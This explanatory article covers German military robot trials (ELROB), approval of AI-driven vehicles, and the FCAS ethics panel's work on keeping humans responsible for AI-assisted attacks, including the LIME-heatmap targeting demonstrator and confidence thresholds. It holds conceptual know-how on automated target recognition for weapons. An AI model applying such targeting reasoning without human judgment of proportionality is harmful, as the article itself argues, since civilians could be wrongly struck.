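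Scores would be difficult to compare anyway, because FKIE moved reconnaissance from an urban setting to open terrain and casualty rescue from a tunnel to the outdoors. In *ELROB 2026* (2026), Fraunhofer FKIE's preview of the trial, Schneider calls this constant redesign a response to rising demands on robots. The changes keep the tasks relevant for the Bundeswehr, but ELROB can't measure progress the way a fixed benchmark would.

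### What a competition can show

Developers of outdoor robots mostly test their own machines on courses they choose. Schneider and Wildermuth, in *Results of the European Land Robot Trial and Their Usability for Benchmarking*, consider "proof by video" insufficient and suggest competitions as one remedy. Markus Höpflinger, who managed the 2026 trial for armasuisse, told Kolb in *ELROB 2026* (2026) that glossy brochures and staged videos often distort what is possible. At ELROB, buyers can watch competing robots attempt the same task on unfamiliar ground, and a failure there is good evidence of a weakness.

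A success is weaker evidence than a failure. A robot that fails on one run in five has an 80 percent chance of completing any single run. To be 95 percent confident that a robot fails on fewer than one run in twenty, testers would need to see 59 successful runs in a row. No team at ELROB gets close to that many, and the robots there do not come under fire.

For teamwork with soldiers, the biggest gap is that each team brings its own operator, and even the guide in the mule task is a team member. A tired soldier may not be able to tell from a robot's movements what has gone wrong, as an engineer who helped build it often can.

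The Bundeswehr has tried robots with its own infantry. In 2020 it tested two commercially available models at the Lehnin training area in Brandenburg, with technical support from FKIE, according to Army Recognition's *Bundeswehr German Army tests available UGV*. The robots carried loads and could follow a soldier. After two such exercises, the soldiers and experts agreed that the systems were ready for procurement, according to Fraunhofer FKIE's *Scientifically supported Bundeswehr test series puts transport robots through their paces*. Spartanat (2022) reported that robots also supported soldiers during live firing in later trials at Jägerbrück.

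This verdict seems to contradict Schneider's in 2026 because the robots had an easier job. When a robot follows a soldier, the soldier chooses the path, but the ELROB mule also has to return alone when someone has blocked the way. An army could sensibly buy robots that follow soldiers without waiting for ones that can also return alone. Ukraine already uses ground robots for evacuation, supplies and reconnaissance, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. Rheinmetall (2026) announced in July that British soldiers had run an autonomous truck convoy at the end of two weeks' training, though this is a supplier's account of its own course. Schneider told Kolb shortly before the Thun trial that the vast majority of armies had not yet widely adopted ground robots.

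### Why a working prototype may not enter service

An army needs a manufacturer that can build a robot in quantity and deliver spare parts without an overnight drive to Stuttgart. It also needs approval to use the robot around people, which Koch wants developers to plan for from the start. He would extend engineering standards such as the V-model to training data. In the V-model, engineers first define what the whole system must do and derive requirements for each component. They then test every requirement, starting with the components and ending with the complete system.

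When a transport robot must stop for people, engineers can specify and test its braking distance in the usual way. But if a neural network recognises the people, the robot's behaviour also depends on the network's training images, so Koch, in his interview with Dickmann, asked for traceable data as well.

If the robot drove towards a soldier lying in tall grass, investigators could check whether the training images included anyone lying down. Good records make such a fault easier to find and correct, but they can't rule out others. The approval authority would still need many test runs, and more after each retraining. Koch accepts that nobody can fully prove how such a system will behave, but argues that a legal framework can permit its use as long as responsibilities are clearly defined.

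Koch didn't name the German drone programme that he says failed over approval, so outsiders can't check his account. Approval is also an issue for InterRoC, a current research project for BAAINBw that won the convoy task in 2024 and 2026. Rheinmetall took it over shortly before the Thun trial, according to EDR Magazine's *Rheinmetall takes over InterRoC VII*. Chomsky reports in *Quantum Systems and Daimler Truck to develop autonomous convoy technology* that the project also has to examine the basis for a standard certification process for the Bundeswehr's autonomous transport vehicles. This suggests that the Bundeswehr doesn't have such a process yet, even for trucks that follow a crewed vehicle.

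## Can the design of an AI system keep a human responsible for an attack?

An authority that approves an uncrewed truck has to know whether it will stop for people, but with a weapon, someone also has to be responsible for the attack. FKIE has worked on this problem mainly for the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a joint programme of Germany, France and Spain. The three countries planned a crewed fighter that would fly with uncrewed aircraft (remote carriers) and exchange data with them over a network (the combat cloud). Germany and France dropped the fighter in June 2026. FKIE's proposals concern the software that finds and selects targets, and the armed forces could also use this software without a new fighter.

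### The expert panel

FKIE and Airbus, the lead company for the German part of FCAS, founded a panel of experts on responsible technology in 2019. FKIE announced that the panel would propose ethical and legal "guard rails" for the programme. The founders wanted engineers to build them into the design from the start.

The panel's home page, *The responsible use of new technologies in a Future Combat Air System* (FCAS Forum), lists 16 members. Three work for Airbus, and Wolfgang Koch represents FKIE. The others include researchers from think tanks and the Bundeswehr's university in Munich, a foreign ministry official, a theologian and a writer.

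FKIE calls the panel independent and says its members are unpaid. But both founders have a stake in the programme. Airbus hired FKIE and the firm DMI Solutions to build a demonstrator together with the panel, according to Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence*. FKIE has also informally represented the defence ministry in debates about armed drones since 2014, according to the slides *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS* by Koch and Thomas Grohs, who was Airbus's chief engineer for FCAS.

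These ties don't prove that the founders steered the panel's conclusions, but they may have influenced which questions it asked. The FCAS Forum (2021) published minutes of its October meeting, which include a comment that the discussion should not drift into whether there will be AI at all. A panel that assumes there will be AI can improve a weapon but is unlikely to advise against building it. The minutes also include pointed doubts about the founders' own demonstrator.

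### Koch's argument

In *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems*, Koch (2022) traces the word "responsibility" to the courtroom, where a person has to respond to a judge's questions about their actions. This presupposes free will, and Koch adds that responsibility also requires a willingness to act well even when rules are missing or contradict each other. Machines have neither, so he concludes that only persons can act responsibly or irresponsibly.

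He derives a division of labour from this. "Cognitive" machines combine sensor data into a situation picture. A person studies the picture and decides. "Volitive" machines, named after the Latin for "will", then turn the decision into a long series of commands to sensors, aircraft and weapons.

The person can decide well only if the picture is accurate and the options are lawful, so Koch wants two kinds of assistance. Reflective assistance warns the user of possible errors in the picture. For example, a recognition program may report a vehicle that doesn't exist, or an opponent may have taken over a sensor. Koch calls this "artificial self-criticism". Normative assistance compares the options with the rules of engagement, the orders that state when and how a force may use weapons. At first, the software would check only the simple rules and leave the complex ones to a person. Koch thinks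 it could check more rules as operators learn what it can do.

Koch considers "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" too narrow as definitions of human control. They describe who can act when a weapon fires, but engineers, certifiers and mission planners have already made many of the important decisions by then. FCAS was also supposed to fight at a speed that leaves people less and less time to take part. Koch therefore accepts that fully automated weapons on uncrewed aircraft may be justifiable, or even necessary, in some situations, provided the design guarantees that a distinct "somebody" is always responsible.

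However, making someone responsible doesn't give them control. Suppose a commander authorises a drone to attack air-defence vehicles in an area for two hours, and it hits a fuel truck. The commander is responsible for the attack but never saw the truck. If the developers had never tested the software on fuel trucks, the commander couldn't have known about the danger. Koch also demands that decision-makers always have "full superiority of information" and of options for action. A commander seems unlikely to have either during those two hours.

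### Does a person have to decide on each attack?

Critics of autonomous weapons want a person to decide on each attack. They often call for "meaningful human control", which means that people keep a real understanding of the use of force and real influence over it, though definitions vary. The case for individual decisions is that circumstances change. A launcher that stood alone when the commander gave the order may have a school bus next to it an hour later.

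Two years before Koch's paper, Fraunhofer's defence institutes took a stricter line in a joint position paper, Fraunhofer VVS's *Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Military Weapons Systems*. Koch and FHR's Stefan Brüggenwirth were among its writers. The institutes discourage autonomous systems that target humans directly. They also hold that "effective control" requires a person to understand and judge the entire situation, so clicking yes or no on an AI's proposal isn't enough.

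Yet the same paper gives an example where individual decisions are impossible, because a person can't pick out the drones in a large swarm one by one. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the targets and their surroundings are taken into account. Defence against a swarm destroys machines, and a commander can decide beforehand to treat everything that enters a closed airspace as hostile, which isn't possible for trucks on a public road. Koch's case for automation is therefore much stronger for defence against drones and missiles than for a search among civilian traffic.

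Governments have been debating the same question at the United Nations. According to the FCAS Forum, Germany and France proposed in June 2021 that states renounce lethal weapons that operate completely outside a human chain of command. Their proposal would still allow other weapons with autonomous functions under certain conditions, including sufficient human control. Some countries wanted a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and others wanted no new rules.

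The German-French proposal is compatible with Koch's position. The drone in the fuel truck example operates within a chain of command, because a commander chose its area and type of target. The dispute is over whether the commander's control was "sufficient", and the proposal doesn't settle that.

### The Ethical AI Demonstrator

The panel decided in April 2021 to build a simulator in which people could try out such decisions. *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting simulator, in which the user operates a drone that flies ahead of the main force and looks for enemy air defences among military and civilian vehicles.

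The target in the panel's scenario is the SA-22, a Russian system that carries missiles and guns on a truck. Koch and Grohs explain that it is hard to find because its crew can hide the weapons under a tarpaulin and many civilian and friendly trucks look similar. The United Arab Emirates even mount the system on German-made trucks. Hesitating is also dangerous, since an SA-22 needs only about four to six seconds from acquiring a target to launching a missile.

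The demonstrator plays a synthetic video from Airbus's pilot training simulator. An Airbus program for automatic target recognition marks suspected air-defence systems in the video. A neural network extracts visual features, and a second algorithm uses them to classify the objects. Airbus supplied the program as a black box, so the researchers could see its inputs and outputs but not its inner workings.

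For each detection, the operator sees a heatmap showing which parts of the image influenced the program. The operator then confirms the detection, rejects it or marks it for further investigation. The last option is important because an operator in doubt doesn't have to guess.

Koch had planned a more extensive dialogue in which the operator could also see which sensor was decisive and check whether an attack complied with the rules of engagement. The version that Osswald and colleagues describe works with video and heatmaps.

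### How LIME explains a detection

The heatmaps come from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), a method of explainable AI, which shows users which inputs influenced a model's output. LIME doesn't need access to the inside of a model. It first divides the image into patches and produces many altered copies, each with a different random selection of patches covered up. It runs the recognition program on every copy and records the score for "air-defence system". Then it fits a simple formula to the scores:

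score ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Each z is 1 if its patch is visible and 0 if it is covered. Each w is the weight of that patch, and the heatmap shows patches with high weights in bright colours. Copies that closely resemble the original count more in the fit, because the formula only has to be accurate for this one image.

Suppose LIME covers each patch in half of the copies, and all copies count equally. The program gives an average score of 80 percent when the missile tubes are visible and 30 percent when they are covered, so the tubes get a weight of about 0.5. For the driver's cab, the averages are 57 and 53 percent, so its weight is only 0.04. The heatmap would show the tubes as bright and the cab as dark.

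A heatmap can correctly show what influenced the program and still give the operator a plausible reason to wrongly confirm a target. If the program mistakes pipes on a civilian truck for missile tubes, the heatmap will highlight the pipes as brightly as it would highlight real tubes.

A strange heatmap can be more useful. If the road is bright and the truck dark, the program may have learned to associate air defences with a certain kind of road, and the operator should be suspicious, though the detection could still be right. The simple formula also misses some combinations, such as when the program responds only to tubes and a radar dish together. Because LIME covers patches at random, two runs on the same image can produce somewhat different maps.

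Looking at the image may not help the operator much either. According to the FCAS Forum's minutes, the German Air Force confirmed that recognising the target in this scenario without AI would be "hopeless". An operator who can't recognise the vehicle can hardly check the program's answer, and a heatmap made from the same image adds no independent evidence. A second sensor could add some by detecting an SA-22's radar when it is switched on, since a truck full of pipes has no radar. When a participant at the meeting asked how the scenario would fit into a longer sequence of actions, the answer was that it was only a very first step and that a real mission would need more, such as intercepted signals.

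Osswald and colleagues report no results from users, although the software records their reactions, so experiments would have to show whether the heatmaps help. Koch had planned for users to search for vehicles with and without AI. A third group with AI but no heatmaps would show what the explanations contribute. The test would also have to include many cases in which the program is wrong, because otherwise operators who confirm everything would get excellent results. The panel's minutes record the question of whether the tool lowers the error rate or creates new errors. Both could happen at once if operators find more real targets but also confirm more pipe trucks.

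### What a threshold can and can't do

The demonstrator's scenario also showed operators the program's confidence as a percentage. Some participants in the October 2021 meeting found the percentages hard to use, because 80 percent seems high to one person and low to another. Koch nevertheless sees thresholds as a way to translate some legal rules into software. Attackers must distinguish between civilians and combatants, for example, so the software could block any automatic attack below a certain probability that the target is military. He notes that military reports already use such categories, with "possibly" for less than 30 percent, "likely" for 30 to 90 percent and "probable" for more than 90 percent.

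In a hypothetical example, 10 of the 1,000 vehicles in an area are air-defence systems. A detector finds 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other vehicles.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air-defence systems | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Other vehicles | about 20 | about 970 | 990 |
| Total | about 29 | about 971 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 29 alarms, about 31 percent, are right. Other vehicles outnumber air-defence systems 99 to 1, so even a 2 percent error rate produces 20 false alarms. To be right in 90 percent of its alarms and still find nine systems, the detector could wrongly flag only one of the 990 other vehicles.

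This problem can easily go unnoticed in tests. If the developers test the same detector on 500 air-defence systems and 500 other vehicles, it produces 450 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so 98 percent of its alarms are correct. A percentage on an operator's screen is therefore meaningful only if the developers have adjusted it for how common the targets are in the mission area, which the force may not know.

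An operator can filter out many errors. If the operator correctly confirms 90 percent of the real systems and rejects 90 percent of the false alarms, about 8 real systems and 2 other vehicles remain, so 80 percent of the confirmed targets are real systems. But if most false alarms are lookalike trucks and the operator rejects only half of them, about 10 other vehicles remain, and fewer than half of the confirmed targets are real systems.

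Koch concedes a more basic objection, that such a threshold might imply that attacking two civilians in 100 attacks is acceptable. People also make mistakes, and according to the panel's minutes, an operator in fog or under stress has to act on probabilities even without AI. With a threshold, someone at least has to state the risk. But according to a legal comment in the minutes, rules of engagement will never name a clear percentage, and the person acting is legally responsible. Whoever sets the number would therefore be making part of the operator's decision in advance, which makes a threshold more suitable for blocking doubtful attacks than for authorising the rest.

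Software can't apply every legal rule this way. International humanitarian law also requires proportionality, so an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Koch, drawing on comments by the lawyer Tassilo Singer, gives proportionality as an example of a principle that nobody can currently translate into an algorithm. An SA-22 in an empty field and one beside a hospital might both get a score of 95 percent, but judging proportionality also requires knowing who is nearby and how much the attack would help, which depends on whether the force plans to fly through the area.

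This concession limits full automation. If software can't judge proportionality, a person must, either in advance or at the time of the attack. A commander can judge it in advance for missiles approaching a ship on the open sea, but rarely for trucks in a town. In the town, Koch's own premises come close to supporting the critics' demand for a human decision on each attack.

Fraunhofer VVS proposed dividing a weapon's life into four phases to make it easier to trace who decided what. Developers first build the system and collect evidence that it meets its requirements. A state body with staff trained in law and ethics then checks the rules, training data and models. Military personnel set the parameters before each mission, and the operator then uses the system. If a drone hit a truck carrying pipes, investigators could find out whether the training data lacked such trucks, the threshold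 was too low or the operator ignored a warning. But good records don't ensure that the operator's decision is meaningful, and the institutes wrote that nobody yet knew the minimum level of control a person must have.

### After the fighter

German Chancellor Friedrich Merz and French President Emmanuel Macron agreed to scrap the joint fighter after months of deadlock, Rinke reported on 8 June in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (2026). The programme would have cost about €100 billion. Airbus and its French partner Dassault had fought over control of the project, and the two countries wanted different aircraft. Merz said Germany didn't need a nuclear-capable jet that could land on an aircraft carrier.

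According to Jennings (2026), in *ILA 2026*, joint work is to continue on the other six parts of the programme, including the remote carriers and the combat cloud. Airbus's German branch had the lead for both, according to a table by the DGAP, a German foreign policy think tank. The Miami Herald also reported, after Merz and Macron met in July, that development of the cloud-based systems would continue.

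These are statements of intent, and funding is less certain. The existing FCAS contracts end in 2026, according to *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech* (Sprenger, 2026). The remote carriers also need a crewed aircraft to fly with. Germany could buy more American F-35s, join another country's fighter programme or start its own with Airbus, according to Defence Minister Boris Pistorius in *After FCAS demise, Germany's options include ordering more F-35 warplanes* (Sprenger, 2026). In October, Airbus's chief executive, Guillaume Faury, said the company could join the British-Japanese-Italian fighter project, according to *Airbus eyes UK-Japan-Italy fighter jet deal after rival collapse* (Euronews, 2026).

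Koch's requirements could still be used without the fighter if work on the combat cloud continues, because target recognition and checks on the rules of engagement would run on the cloud's data. A group of researchers proposed in July that any fighter, drone or munition should be certifiable against the cloud's shared architecture, according to European-Security's *Combat Cloud*. Such a standard could, for example, require every system to record who authorised an attack and what information they had. But several governments would have to agree to it, and Koch's panel was mainly German. The panel's home page still describes new fighters teamed with remote carriers as the cornerstone of FCAS, and the latest dated document there is the minutes of a March 2023 meeting.
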